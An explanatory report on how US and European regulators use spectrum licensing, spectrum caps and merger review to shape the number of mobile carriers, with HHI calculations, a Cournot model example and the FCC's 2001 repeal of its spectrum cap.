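# Spectrum caps and merger review as tools for setting the number of mobile carriers

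## Carriers, spectrum and the regulators who decide their number

A mobile carrier, also called a mobile network operator, is a firm that runs its own mobile network on radio spectrum it is licensed to use. Governments issue those licences, which gives them a good deal of power over how many carriers a country has. Regulators in the United States and Europe have used that power to fix the number of licences, limit how much spectrum one firm may hold, reserve spectrum for new firms, and block mergers or attach conditions to them. The United States now has three nationwide carriers: AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon. In July 2025 the Department of Justice, which enforces US competition law, put their combined share at more than 90 percent of roughly 335 million mobile subscriptions and more than 80 percent of the country's mobile spectrum.

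### Spectrum, licences and masts

Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that radio signals can use. Engineers measure frequency in megahertz (MHz), or millions of cycles per second, and gigahertz (GHz), or thousands of megahertz. A mobile licence normally covers a band of frequencies, perhaps 10 or 20 MHz wide, within a defined area.

A call or a download travels by radio between the phone and a base station, the transmitter and receiver on a nearby mast or rooftop. If two base stations transmit at full power on the same frequency in the same place, the phone receives both signals mixed together, and each drowns the other. A single carrier avoids this by planning. The method appears in GAO's *Concerns About Competition in the Cellular Telephone Service Industry* (1992), a study by the audit office of the US Congress. The carrier divides its territory into cells, which at that time measured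 between 1 and 20 miles across. It gives each cell a low-power transmitter and adjusts the power and the antenna so that the signal stays roughly inside the cell. The same frequencies can then serve other callers in nearby areas. Two rival carriers with no common plan could not do this on the same frequencies, so the regulator gives each of them exclusive use of its own band. (Wi-Fi networks do share frequencies, but they transmit at low power over short distances, and their devices wait for a gap before sending.)

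A network's capacity is roughly the number of megahertz the carrier holds, times the number of cells it reuses them in, times the amount of data its equipment packs into each megahertz. A carrier with half the spectrum of its rival therefore needs about twice as many cells to carry the same traffic. The division of spectrum matters for the number of firms because each additional carrier leaves less for the others and raises what they must spend on cells.

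The usefulness of a megahertz depends on its frequency. Low-band spectrum, below 1 GHz, travels further than higher frequencies and passes more easily through walls, as the consumer guide *5G Frequencies in the UK* explains, but it offers limited speed and capacity, mainly because there is little of it. In *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates non-federal use of US spectrum, counted 1,123 MHz suitable and available for mobile service in most of the country, of which only 204 MHz lay below 1 GHz. Mid-band spectrum, which T-Mobile's *Why mid-band matters* defines as the range from 1 to 6 GHz, is more plentiful and carries most of the traffic in cities. GSMA's *The Evolution of Mid Band Mobile Spectrum in the US* (2026) found that mid-bands made up 85 to 91 percent of mobile scans in ten large US cities.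 GSMA is the carriers' trade association and campaigns for more spectrum, but the pattern is what one would expect from the physics.

Low-band signals travel farther than mid-band signals, which makes coverage cheaper. A mast whose signal travels twice as far covers four times the area, so a carrier with low-band spectrum can serve thinly populated areas with far fewer sites. GSMA's *Vision 2030* also stresses this advantage. A carrier with only mid-band spectrum could run a good city network but would struggle to afford a national one.

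A carrier needs both spectrum licences and towers. UScellular, a regional firm, sold its customers and much of its spectrum to T-Mobile in 2025 but kept 4,400 towers to rent out, according to PhoneArena's *FCC approves T-Mobile-USCellular deal paving the way for it to close soon*. It is no longer a carrier. EchoStar, the owner of the Boost Mobile brand, agreed to sell AT&T licences that covered about 99 percent of the US population, but the FCC found in May 2026 that EchoStar already served its customers mainly over the networks of AT&T and T-Mobile.

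### Carriers and resellers

A reseller, or mobile virtual network operator (MVNO), sells mobile service over a carrier's network. The early resellers that GAO described bought blocks of telephone numbers from a carrier at bulk rates, set their own retail prices and handled billing and customer support. They needed much less capital than a carrier because they did not build networks. About 11 million of AT&T's roughly 120 million subscribers now come through resellers.

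GAO concluded that resellers could not stop carriers from using their market power. A reseller buys its main input from the carriers it competes with, so they largely control its costs. GAO cited an analysis by the economist Jerry Hausman, who found no statistically significant link between the number of resellers in a large cellular market and the retail price there.

That conclusion came from markets with only two carriers. Wholesale terms can improve where more carriers compete to host resellers. The Department of Justice observed in 2019 that rivalry between Sprint and T-Mobile for this business had helped some resellers to innovate. Resellers do not count as replacements for carriers, but they can add to competition, and how much they add depends on how many carriers they can buy from.

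### Who decides

Spectrum regulators and competition authorities share the decision over how many mobile carriers a market has. Spectrum regulators issue licences and approve their transfer between firms, while competition authorities review mergers. In the European Union, national governments and regulators license spectrum, and the European Commission reviews the largest mergers. In the United States, the FCC handles licences and the Department of Justice reviews mergers. A merger of carriers nearly always involves transferring licences, so it has to clear both agencies.

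The two reviews differ most in who has to prove what, a contrast set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Merger Review Authority of the Federal Communications Commission* (2009). The Department of Justice cannot forbid a merger by itself. If it objects and cannot settle with the firms, it must sue in federal court and persuade a judge that the merger would substantially lessen competition. Before the FCC, the firms must show that the transfer of licences serves the "public interest, convenience and necessity", a Communications Act standard that covers competition as well as matters such as coverage, service quality and sound spectrum management. The Congressional Research Service notes that a merger that left competition unchanged would probably survive in court, but the FCC could still refuse it.

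The FCC's 2026 decision on AT&T and EchoStar shows how the FCC reviews a deal. The agency first checks that the firms are qualified to hold licences and that the deal breaks no statute or rule. Next it looks for harms, including harm to competition, and then for benefits, which the applicants must prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). It may attach conditions. If it still cannot find that the deal serves the public interest, it must send the application to a hearing.

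In July 2025 the Department of Justice closed its investigation of T-Mobile's purchase of UScellular without suing, and the FCC approved the transfer of the licences. The department accepted that customers would lose a local firm with distinctive plans, but judged that UScellular could not keep up with the rising cost of network investment and that its network would slowly deteriorate. When it closed the investigation, it also warned that further concentration of spectrum in the three national carriers threatened the chances of a fourth emerging.

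### Measuring concentration

Both bodies need to measure how concentrated a market is. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) explains that it is calculated by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. The index approaches zero in a market of many small firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market (100² = 10,000).

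Take a country with four carriers whose shares are 35, 30, 20 and 15 percent:

35² + 30² + 20² + 15² = 1,225 + 900 + 400 + 225 = 2,750

Now let the two smallest merge, and suppose that they keep all their customers. The new firm has 35 percent:

35² + 30² + 35² = 1,225 + 900 + 1,225 = 3,350

The index rises by 600, which is twice the product of the merging firms' shares (2 × 20 × 15). The rise always equals twice this product because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by 2ab, so it depends only on the merging firms' shares.

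Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure. In the example, that number falls from about 3.6 to just under 3. Mobile markets are concentrated by ordinary standards. Four carriers of equal size give an index of 2,500, the lowest possible in a four-carrier market. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 US merger guidelines, calls a market highly concentrated above 1,800. A country would need six carriers of about equal size to fall below that line.

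The HHI is also calculated from shares of customers, so a deal that transfers spectrum but no customers leaves it unchanged, even if the buyer gets frequencies that a future rival would have needed. For this reason, the FCC did not apply its HHI test to the sale of EchoStar's licences and looked at shares of spectrum instead.

### Maximums, minimums and the existing number

A regulator that issues a fixed number of licences in an area sets the maximum number of carriers there. A cap on how much spectrum one firm may hold sets a minimum, because no small group of firms can take it all. A merger decision either keeps the existing number of carriers or lowers it.

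The US cellular duopoly is the clearest case of a maximum number of carriers. GAO recounts that the FCC first planned to license one cellular carrier in each area, but by 1980 had come to believe that two could divide the available spectrum. Bill Adler, who headed the agency's mobile services division in the early 1980s, said in RCR Wireless' *Cellular licenses* that too many competitors would leave each with too little spectrum, while too few would weaken competition. In April 1981 the FCC settled on two and split 40 MHz into two licences of 20 MHz, an amount it thought sufficient at least to begin service. One licence went to the local telephone company and the other to a firm with no ties to a local telephone company. The FCC used this arrangement in 734 market areas, 306 metropolitan and 428 rural.

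The rules also barred any firm from controlling both systems in an area, but they could not make licensees build quickly. GAO reported in 1992 that every metropolitan area had service, but nearly a quarter of rural areas still lacked a second working network. When the FCC released another 10 MHz for cellular service in 1986, it added no new carriers and divided the spectrum equally between the two existing licensees.

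The industry grew fast under these rules, from fewer than 100,000 subscribers in 1984 to more than seven million in 1991. It is harder to say whether customers paid too much. GAO found that the two carriers' best prices were close, and often nearly identical, in about two-thirds of the markets it compared, and differed by more than 10 percent in the rest. Average prices, adjusted for inflation, had fallen by about 27 percent since the mid-1980s. GAO found no evidence of collusion, but prices can be similar with or without strong competition, and neither the FCC nor the states collected the cost and revenue data needed to distinguish the two cases. GAO's case against the duopoly rested mainly on the economic theory that two firms with similar products, protected by the regulator from new entrants, would find it easy to avoid competing on price.

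In 1995 the FCC wrote that the duopoly had made cellular service "less than fully competitive". By then it had allocated 143 MHz, almost three times the cellular allocation, to a new generation of mobile services and was auctioning the licences. The additional licences raised the maximum number of carriers but did not ensure that new ones would enter, since the two incumbents in each area could have tried to buy the licences. To secure a minimum number of carriers, the agency had adopted a cap of 45 MHz per firm in 1994. Even William Beckwith, who wanted the cap repealed, described it in *Cutting the Cord* (1999) as a way to guarantee that numerous new providers could get the spectrum they needed.

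If all the spectrum in an area is to be used, the number of licence holders must be at least the total spectrum divided by the cap, rounded up. For example, a regulator that licenses 200 MHz and lets no firm hold more than 50 MHz needs at least four licence holders. But a licence holder may never become a full carrier, as EchoStar's history shows. Some spectrum may also go unsold, in which case the cap has kept it from the firms that would have used it.

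A merger decision has a similar weakness. If an authority approves a merger between two of four carriers, three remain, unless it makes the firms sell enough spectrum and other assets to set up a new one. If it blocks the merger, four remain at first, but it cannot make the smaller firm's owners keep investing. A carrier in UScellular's position might have stayed in business for some years while its network fell further behind.

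## Choosing how many carriers to aim for

A regulator's target number is the number of carriers it tries to reach or keep, whether or not it announces one. More carriers usually mean lower prices, because each has more rivals to lose customers to. But each carrier must pay for its own network, and the same customers have to cover the cost of all the networks. If those customers cannot pay for four networks, a regulator that wants four carriers will not have them for long.

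### A worked example

Economists often study this trade-off with a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Each firm decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' quantities as given, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the total amount offered. The model suits mobile service fairly well because a carrier commits to a network capacity in advance and then sets prices to fill it.

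Suppose the price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total quantity sold. Each carrier pays 20 per unit supplied, plus a fixed 300 for its network. Selling one more unit earns a carrier P − 20 but lowers the price by 1 on each of the q units it already sells. The carrier therefore expands until P − 20 = q. With N identical carriers, Q = Nq, so 80 − Nq = q, and each carrier sells q = 80/(N + 1).

With three carriers, each sells 20 units at a price of 40 and earns 20 × 20 = 400 before its fixed cost and 100 after it. With four, each sells 16 units at a price of 36, earns 256 before its fixed cost and loses 44 after it. The table also shows consumer surplus, the amount customers were willing to pay beyond what they did pay, and total welfare, which is consumer surplus plus all the carriers' profits.

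| Carriers | Price | Profit per carrier | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 1,300 | 800 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 411 | 1,422 | 2,244 |
| 3 | 40.0 | 100 | 1,800 | 2,100 |
| 4 | 36.0 | −44 | 2,048 | 1,872 |
| 5 | 33.3 | −122 | 2,222 | 1,611 |

Consumer surplus rises with every new carrier, but total welfare is highest at two, and no more than three can survive. Regulators who agree on every fact about the market could therefore still aim for different numbers, three if they count only consumer surplus and two if they give profits equal weight.

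The government could also pay to keep a fourth carrier. Covering the losses of all four would cost 176, and customers gain 248 when the number rises from three to four, so they could fund the subsidy through their taxes and still be 72 better off. The three original carriers would lose their combined profit of 300.

Sharing masts and equipment might cut the fixed cost to 200. Four carriers would then each make a profit of 56, but with five, each would lose 22. Total welfare would still be highest with two carriers, though only slightly (2,444 against 2,400 for three). A fourth carrier would increase welfare only if the fixed cost fell below 72.

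How far sharing can cut the cost is disputed. In *Mobile network mergers and investment incentives* (2026), Linda Gratz, an economist at the consultancy Compass Lexecon, thinks competition authorities have often been too quick to treat sharing agreements as an alternative to a merger. Two carriers that share a network must keep agreeing on upgrades they could not have foreseen when they signed the contract, and their interests may diverge, whereas a merged firm can decide alone. But carriers that share a network still compete with each other for customers, which a merger would end.

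### Why too many firms may enter

In the example, three carriers enter although two would be better for total welfare. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) attributes this to the business-stealing effect, in which a new firm takes sales from its rivals. When the third carrier enters, the first two each cut their sales from 26.7 units to 20, so 13.3 of the newcomer's 20 units come from its rivals and only 6.7 are new. Customers value the new units at about 43 each, and supplying them costs 20 each, so the gain is about 156. The third network costs 300, so society loses 144. The carrier enters anyway because its owners earn as much from a customer taken from a rival as from a new one.

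Their result assumes that total output rises as firms enter, that each firm's output falls, and that the price does not drop below the cost of supplying one more unit. If the number of firms could be a fraction, free entry would never produce fewer firms than the best number, and it would produce more whenever the price is above that cost. With whole numbers, entry can fall short by at most one firm. In a market with the same straight-line demand as the example, seven firms enter where three would be best, and twenty-six where eight would be. The waste is smaller than those numbers suggest because the extra firms also bring the price down. It is 7.8 percent of the surplus the market could have produced in the first case and 3.8 percent in the second.

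*Free Exit And Social Inefficiency* extends the argument to firms leaving the market. If demand turns out low and firms could recover part of their fixed costs by closing, too few may leave. A merger is one way for a carrier to leave, so this gives some theoretical support to regulators who let weak carriers merge.

None of this proves that mobile markets have too many carriers. Mankiw and Whinston assume a planner who can choose the number of firms but cannot control their prices. They also show that differences between firms' products can reverse the result. A new carrier that offers something different, such as better rural coverage or a plan without a contract, creates value for customers that it does not fully collect as revenue, so too few such firms may enter. Whether a fourth carrier is wasteful depends a good deal on whether it offers much the same service as the other three.

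### Sunk costs and the size of the market

In the example, when the number of customers quadruples, the number of carriers the country can support rises less than fourfold, from three to eight, because each new carrier lowers the price and leaves less margin to pay for networks. The economist John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), gave a further reason why large markets can stay concentrated. A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot get back if it leaves. Technology may fix its size, as the example assumes, but firms may also choose to spend more on research, advertising or quality to win customers. Firms gain more from outspending rivals in a bigger market, so spending grows with the market and there may be little room for additional firms.

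Mobile carriers have both kinds of sunk cost. They need a minimum network before they can sell anything, and then they compete on coverage and speed. Gratz puts network construction and upgrades at 40 to 60 percent of carriers' capital spending, and says that spectrum auctions can reach 30 to 50 percent over a licence period. Amaya, Bahia and Castells (2026), in *Efficient operator scale in European mobile markets*, count three principal carriers each in China, the United States and Australia, despite their very different populations. Sutton's theory predicts roughly this pattern, but governments shaped all three markets through licensing, so the pattern cannot confirm the theory.

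The number of carriers a market can support therefore varies. It falls when carriers start an expensive race to build a new generation of network, and a regulator lowers it further by requiring wider coverage or charging more for spectrum.

### Quality and investment

The carriers in the example all sell the same service at a fixed quality. Real carriers decide how much to invest, and economists disagree about how the number of rivals affects that decision. Having fewer, larger carriers encourages investment because each can spread the cost of an upgrade over more customers. Competition also encourages it, because a carrier with more rivals has more to lose by falling behind. If the first effect is stronger in fragmented markets and the second in concentrated ones, investment will rise with concentration up to a point and then fall, a pattern economists call an inverted U.

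Much of the argument depends on whether investment is counted nationally or per network. Suppose a country's carriers invest a total of 1,200 a year. That is 300 each with four networks and 400 each with three. A customer normally uses only one network, so they could get a better one even if national investment stayed the same. Gratz uses this reasoning to explain how quality can improve after a merger even if total investment falls, since some of the earlier spending duplicated fixed costs.

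By this arithmetic, two networks would be better than three, and one better than two. Gratz accepts this, and so makes the case depend on whether enough rivalry remains to make carriers spend the savings on their networks, which is hard to know in advance. When Britain's competition authority approved the merger of Vodafone and Three in 2024, it accepted that the merged firm would have better reasons to invest, but it also legally required the firm to carry out its investment plan.

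### Unequal carriers

Gratz also argues that three well-matched carriers can compete harder than four unequal ones. In 2021 the two stronger British carriers earned returns on capital of 20 and 14 percent, while Vodafone and Three each earned less than 3 percent. Vodafone and Three could not put much pressure on the other two, which could do well without competing very hard.

A small change to the example shows when this argument works. Suppose two carriers keep their unit cost of 20 and two weaker ones have a unit cost of 30. In Cournot's model, the price is 100 plus the sum of the unit costs, divided by the number of carriers plus one. That gives 200/5 = 40, the same price that three equal carriers charged. With the fixed cost at 300, the strong carriers earn 100 each and the weak ones lose 200 each.

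If the weak pair merge and cut their unit cost to 20, the price stays at 40, the country pays for one fewer network, and the merged firm makes a profit. If the merged firm's unit cost stays at 30, the price rises to 42.5. If the weak carriers' unit costs had been only 25, the price before the merger would have been 38, and the merger would raise it to 40 even if the firm achieved all its savings. The argument for three matched carriers therefore depends on how far the weak pair's costs were above their rivals' and on whether the merger closes that gap.

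### Collusion and price wars

A regulator also learns little from the number of carriers if they do not compete. Mankiw and Whinston describe firms that enter freely and then behave as a cartel. With the numbers used here, the cartel would charge the monopoly price of 60 and share a margin of 1,600, which is enough to cover the fixed costs of five carriers at 300 each. Customers would have five networks to choose from but would pay the same as under a monopoly, and total welfare would fall to 900.

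Very fierce competition has the opposite effect. If two carriers would undercut each other until the price reached 20, neither could pay for its network. A potential second carrier that foresees this stays out, leaving the first with a monopoly. Total welfare is then 2,100, compared with 2,600 if there were two networks and a price of 20.

Most markets lie between these extremes, and a merger can move a market from one towards the other. Firms generally find it easier to avoid competing on price when there are few of them and their costs are similar. Having three matched carriers, as some advocate, may therefore create the conditions for tacit collusion (coordination without explicit agreement) as well as for stronger rivalry.

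### American officials who defended four

US officials gave the clearest defence of a particular number of carriers between 2011 and 2014. In August 2011 the Department of Justice sued to stop AT&T from buying T-Mobile for $39 billion. Deputy Attorney General James Cole said that only four national providers served over 90 percent of the market and that "preserving competition among them is crucial" (ABC News, *Justice Department Blocks Merger Between AT&T and T-Mobile Cellphone Networks*, 2011). FCC staff also concluded that the deal would significantly harm competition (Congressional Research Service, *The Proposed AT&T/T-Mobile Merger*). The firms abandoned the deal in December.

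Two years later Sprint was considering a bid for T-Mobile. In an interview summarised in the Benton Institute's *Wireless Mergers Will Draw Scrutiny, Antitrust Chief Says*, William Baer, by then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said it would be hard to make a persuasive case for going from four firms to three. When Sprint dropped the idea in August 2014, FCC chairman Wheeler (2014) was blunter in *FCC Chairman Wheeler’s Statement On Competition In The Mobile Marketplace*: "Four national wireless providers is good for American consumers".

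As evidence, these officials mainly cited what T-Mobile had done since 2011. Baer (2014), in *Reflections on Antitrust Enforcement in the Obama Administration*, listed T-Mobile's $4 billion investment in its network, its plans without annual contracts, and its offer to pay the termination fees of customers who left its rivals. T-Mobile gained 648,000 subscribers in the third quarter of 2013. In response, AT&T offered credits to T-Mobile customers who switched, Sprint offered cheap unlimited plans, and all three rivals let customers upgrade their phones earlier.

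Tom Wheeler had once represented the mobile industry in Washington and knew the argument for larger carriers. In a speech to a carriers' trade show, *Prepared Remarks of FCC Chairman Tom Wheeler* (2014), he granted that "achieving scale is good economics". But he remained sceptical of mergers between major carriers, and said the industry's $260 billion of investment over ten years had shown that competition drives capital spending.

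Baer and Wheeler were defending their own agencies' records, and neither could show what would have happened with three carriers. T-Mobile's revival shows that the smallest of four could still find money to invest and could unsettle the others, though the very large fee AT&T reportedly paid for abandoning the purchase presumably helped. The investment total shows that carriers spent heavily while they competed, but not that three would have spent less. Neither man explained why four was the right number rather than five. They started from the four carriers the country had and expected anyone who wanted fewer to justify the change.

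Fruits, Hurwitz and colleagues (2019) argued against this position in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Mergers*, while the authorities were considering a later attempt by T-Mobile and Sprint to merge. They reviewed 18 studies and found little or no support for a general claim that four carriers are best. Some studies pointed to three, and Fruits and colleagues thought four might suit densely populated countries and two might suit small, scattered populations. Their institute, the International Center for Law & Economics, takes money from telecoms firms among others, though it says no donor provides more than a tenth of its budget. The review also gives little support to a general rule of three since, by its own account, the studies disagreed about prices and total investment was not significantly lower in countries with four carriers.

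### European authorities and the "magic number"

European officials have avoided naming a number. In October 2015, the European competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said in New York that there was "no magic number" and that the European Commission judged each case on its facts. In the same speech, reported by Mobile World Live, she said that research linked mergers from four carriers to three with higher prices but not with more investment per subscriber. Shortly before the speech, two Danish carriers had abandoned a merger that would have left the country with three. Vestager had objected to it partly because she doubted that the firms' offers would produce a new fourth carrier.

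Many people in the industry did not believe the denial. The consultancy Strand Consult complained in 2015 that the EU could describe competition only by counting carriers, and argued that the economics of investment favoured fewer. The lawyer Kellezi (2015) wrote in *Magic Numbers and Merger Control in the Telecommunications Sector* that four was a must for some regulators, while the industry's own magic number was three. A later trade article, *EU's Vestager says in-market mergers are bad news*, concluded that the Commission would not back a reduction in the number of carriers, whatever it said about numbers.

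Vestager had a reason to avoid naming a number. An authority that must justify each decision on the evidence would probably weaken its position in court if it announced a number beforehand. The sceptics overstated their case. In 2018 the Commission let T-Mobile and Tele2 merge in the Netherlands without conditions, which cut the number of carriers from four to three. The Commission's position looks more like a strong presumption in favour of the existing number than a fixed rule.

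The theory behind the presumption is that excessive consolidation weakens the incentive to innovate. Vestager argued this in June 2015 and gave Free Mobile's entry in France as an example of competition stimulating infrastructure, according to Out-Law. National authorities in Belgium, Ireland, the Czech Republic, Portugal, the Netherlands and Austria have since taken a similar position. The Austrian Federal Competition Authority's *Statement by six National Competition Authorities on the telecommunications market* presents their joint view that size alone does not create efficient infrastructure and that lenient merger control can weaken investment. These authorities have an institutional interest in strict merger control because they apply it.

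### Operators and the case for three

The GSMA, the carriers' trade association, also used Vestager's phrase in its 2026 statement on the EU's draft merger guidelines, agreeing that there is "no magic number for operators in a given country". Amaya and colleagues, who are GSMA economists, urge governments to look less at the number of carriers and more at whether each is large enough to be efficient. They report that since 2016 carriers have invested about 48 percent more per connection in European countries with three carriers than in those with four, and they estimate that investment peaks where the HHI is between 3,100 and 4,000.

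Three equal carriers have an index of 3,333, so in practice the recommendation is close to a target of three. But the index is a poor guide to the kind of market Gratz recommends. Four carriers with shares of 45, 30, 15 and 10 percent have an index of 3,250, which is within the supposed best range, even though a merger of the weaker two is meant to fix this kind of lopsided market.

The GSMA's members have an obvious interest in how many carriers regulators aim for. In the worked example, each survivor's profit rises from 100 to 411 when three carriers become two. That does not make the association's economics wrong, but its arguments are not always consistent. Amaya and colleagues treat higher investment as a sign that a market is working. In a submission on the draft guidelines, Connect Europe and the GSMA (2026) argue that a fall in investment should not by itself count as harm, because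 spending does not automatically improve service. By that reasoning, a rise should not by itself count as a benefit. Faster speeds would be better evidence, and Amaya and colleagues also report speeds about 15 percent higher in countries with three carriers.

The submission also claims that fewer, stronger carriers may be more resilient, since they can afford larger batteries at their sites and harden their networks against storms. But a country with one fewer network has less to fall back on when one fails, so each network's added resilience has to be weighed against the loss of a backup.

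There is also disagreement about whether European carriers are too poor to invest. Economists at the Commission found that 14 large groups, taken together, covered their cost of capital over the period from 2014 to 2024. Gratz replies that an average of strong and weak firms describes none of them, and that in recent years even the median national business has barely covered its cost of capital. Gratz has advised both telecoms companies and parties that opposed a mobile merger, so she has had interests on both sides.

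Her argument requires a regulator to predict whether a weak carrier will stay weak, and experience is mixed. Three was a disruptive force in Britain when the Commission blocked its merger with O2 in 2016, but by 2024 Gratz was describing it as too small to compete effectively. T-Mobile was the smallest of the four American carriers when AT&T tried to buy it in 2011, and within two years it was taking customers from the others.

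## Limiting how much spectrum one carrier may hold

A regulator that sets a spectrum cap must decide which bands count, how to draw the areas it applies to, and when a shareholder in a carrier counts as holding its licences. The FCC made these decisions for the 45 MHz cap it adopted in 1994. *1998 Biennial Regulatory Review Spectrum Aggregation Limits for Wireless Telecommunications Carriers* (1999), the FCC order that kept the cap with some changes, gives the fullest account of them.

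### How the 1994 cap worked

The FCC counted three kinds of spectrum toward the cap: the original cellular licences, the newer personal communications services (PCS) licences it was about to auction, and specialised mobile radio (SMR), a dispatch service that Nextel had turned into a phone network. It counted no more than 10 MHz of any firm's SMR holdings.

Cellular and PCS licences had different boundaries, so the FCC needed a rule for partial overlaps. It added a firm's cellular and PCS spectrum together if at least 10 percent of the people in the PCS area also lived in the cellular area. For example, a firm might hold 30 MHz in a PCS area of one million people and a 25 MHz cellular licence that partly overlaps that area. If the cellular licence covers 120,000 of those people, the firm's total is 55 MHz, over the limit. If it covers only 90,000, the FCC ignores the overlap, even though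 the firm holds 55 MHz where those 90,000 people live. The FCC accepted this because it thought such a small overlap gave a carrier little market power.

Carriers and investors often owned shares in several licensees. The FCC treated anyone with 20 percent or more of a licensee as holding all of its spectrum. The threshold was 40 percent for small businesses and rural telephone companies, and in 1999 the agency extended that higher threshold to banks, insurers and other passive institutional investors. It also treated a licensee's directors, officers, some managers, and partners in joint marketing agreements as holding its spectrum. Loans did not count, and options to buy shares counted only once the holder used them. Where someone invested through a chain of companies, the FCC multiplied the stakes. For example, a non-controlling 40 percent stake in a company that owned 40 percent of a licensee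 counted as 16 percent, below the threshold.

AT&T wanted the FCC to count only stakes that gave control. The agency refused, partly because a stake can weaken competition without giving control. Suppose a carrier raises its price and loses customers worth $1,000 in profit to a rival. If the carrier owns 30 percent of the rival, and the rival earns the same profit from those customers, the carrier recovers $300. A control test would also have required the FCC to investigate each investment separately.

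The 1999 order closed a gap in these rules. An investor could put shares in a trust, hand the votes to a trustee and still collect the profits, but the FCC had counted the shares only against whoever could vote or sell them. The FCC now counted them against the trustee, the person who set up the trust and the beneficiary.

Firms could ask for waivers. A minority investor had to show that a single unaffiliated owner held at least half the votes, that the investor had no regular influence on the licensee and was unlikely to harm competition, and that the public would benefit. BellSouth sought a waiver and argued that SMR used only for data should not count toward the cap. The FCC rejected both requests, and a federal appeals court upheld its decisions in 1999. The court observed that a spectrum cap "might actually require a bright-line rule to be effective".

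### Turning megahertz into a number of carriers

By 1999 the cap covered 180 MHz of spectrum: 50 MHz of cellular, 120 MHz of PCS and 10 MHz of SMR. With a limit of 45 MHz per firm, each area would have at least four licence holders if firms held all of it. Omnipoint, one of the newer carriers, proposed a limit of 70 MHz, and a group representing rural carriers proposed 90 MHz. The table shows the most concentrated division of the spectrum that each limit would allow, with an HHI calculated from shares of spectrum.

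| Cap (MHz) | Share of 180 MHz | Fewest licence holders | Most concentrated division (MHz) | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 25% | 4 | 45, 45, 45, 45 | 2,500 |
| 55 | 31% | 4 | 55, 55, 55, 15 | 2,870 |
| 70 | 39% | 3 | 70, 70, 40 | 3,519 |
| 90 | 50% | 2 | 90, 90 | 5,000 |

The FCC rejected a 90 MHz cap because it could restore the duopoly that PCS was created to end. It also rejected a 55 MHz cap for cities because, although four licence holders would remain, the fourth might have only 15 MHz, too little to be a significant competitor.

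The agency raised the cap to 55 MHz in rural areas. It thought few sparsely populated places could support many networks, so spectrum that a tighter cap kept free for new rivals would probably go unused. A higher limit would let cellular and PCS firms form partnerships and extend their coverage.

The FCC considered lifting the cap only where five or more carriers were operating, but decided that this would encourage a rush to merge. The first two carriers to combine might get permission, and the next two would then be refused because the market had become more concentrated.

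### Competition against capacity

The large carriers wanted the FCC to abolish the cap. A carrier short of spectrum has to spend more on cells and antennas, and customers eventually pay part of the extra cost. Several carriers also expected to need more than 45 MHz for third-generation (3G) networks, which would offer faster data.

Beckwith added that the cap hindered a much larger benefit, a mobile service good enough to replace the landline. The FCC was not convinced, because it reasoned that if there were more licence holders, one was more likely to try to take customers from the landline company. If only a few carriers were left, one would probably belong to the landline company and would have the least reason to try.

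Defenders of the cap pointed out that the two original cellular carriers together still served at least 70 percent of subscribers in 188 of 203 large urban markets. The FCC worried that mergers would undo the recent gains before the newer carriers had finished building their networks. A fixed limit was also quicker to apply than individual review, particularly in auctions, where the agency would otherwise have to assess every bidder in advance or risk having to sell a licence again. The cap also covered purchases of large minority stakes, which did not need the FCC's approval as transfers of control.

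Supporters and opponents of the cap both had price studies. Economists working for Bell Atlantic found that prices dropped sharply when a third carrier entered a market but hardly moved when a fourth and fifth followed. PCIA, a trade association that supported the cap, submitted a study by the Yankee Group, a research firm, which found that the average price per minute in New York fell by 18 percent after the first PCS carrier arrived as the third carrier, and by a further 30 percent after the second arrived as the fourth. Neither result is conclusive, because interested parties supplied both and prices were falling anyway as digital networks spread.

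The FCC also cited a model by the economist Reinhard Selten in which four or fewer firms always form a cartel, five do so 22 percent of the time, and six about 1 percent of the time. The agency did not claim that the model fully applied to mobile carriers. Taken at face value, the model would have supported a tighter cap, since the 45 MHz cap guaranteed only four licence holders.

Most carriers in most places had room to grow under the cap. Nobel (2001), in *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap*, reported that Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream were at the 45 MHz limit in several markets. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2002) found only four cases of a carrier at the cap in the 50 largest metropolitan areas, and seven in a sample of 80 rural areas. These figures slightly understate how many carriers the cap constrained, because a carrier with 40 MHz could add only 5 MHz, and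 sellers rarely offered blocks that small.

### The vote to end the cap

By then, political pressure favored repeal. Furchtgott-Roth (2001), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Harold Furchtgott-Roth*, called the cap a drastic remedy that "continues to search for a corresponding competitive ill". In October the Bush administration asked the FCC to repeal the cap at once (Gregson, *Bush administration calls for spectrum cap repeal*). Nancy Victory, the Commerce Department official who signed the request, argued that competition was already vigorous and that other safeguards existed.

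On 8 November 2001 the FCC's commissioners voted 3–1 to end the cap on 1 January 2003. Until then, the limit would be 55 MHz everywhere (FCC 2001). The delay was meant to give the agency time to prepare to review deals one by one.

The majority based its case on the growth of competition, not on a general shortage of spectrum. Three-quarters of Americans lived in a county where at least five carriers offered some service, and mobile prices had fallen by 12.3 percent in 2000. By law, the FCC had to repeal or modify any rule that competition had made unnecessary. It found that most carriers had enough spectrum and that demand was generally unlikely to exceed capacity in the next year or two, except perhaps in some dense cities.

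That reasoning is weak if the cap had helped produce the competition, because the competition might not last without it. The FCC answered that it and the Department of Justice could still stop harmful deals, and that reviewing each deal individually would avoid blocking good ones. But it admitted that tacit collusion becomes more likely as the number of competitors falls.

Copps (2001), the one dissenter, thought the majority had not studied the consequences. In *Press Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*, he said that waivers or a higher limit could deal with any local shortage. He suspected that repeal was, for some, "more about corporate mergers than it is about anything else", and noted that financial analysts were already picking takeover candidates.

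### From six national carriers to four

In 2001 the United States had six national carriers: AT&T Wireless, Cingular, Nextel, Sprint, Verizon and VoiceStream, which later became T-Mobile. Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004 and Sprint merged with Nextel in 2005, leaving four.

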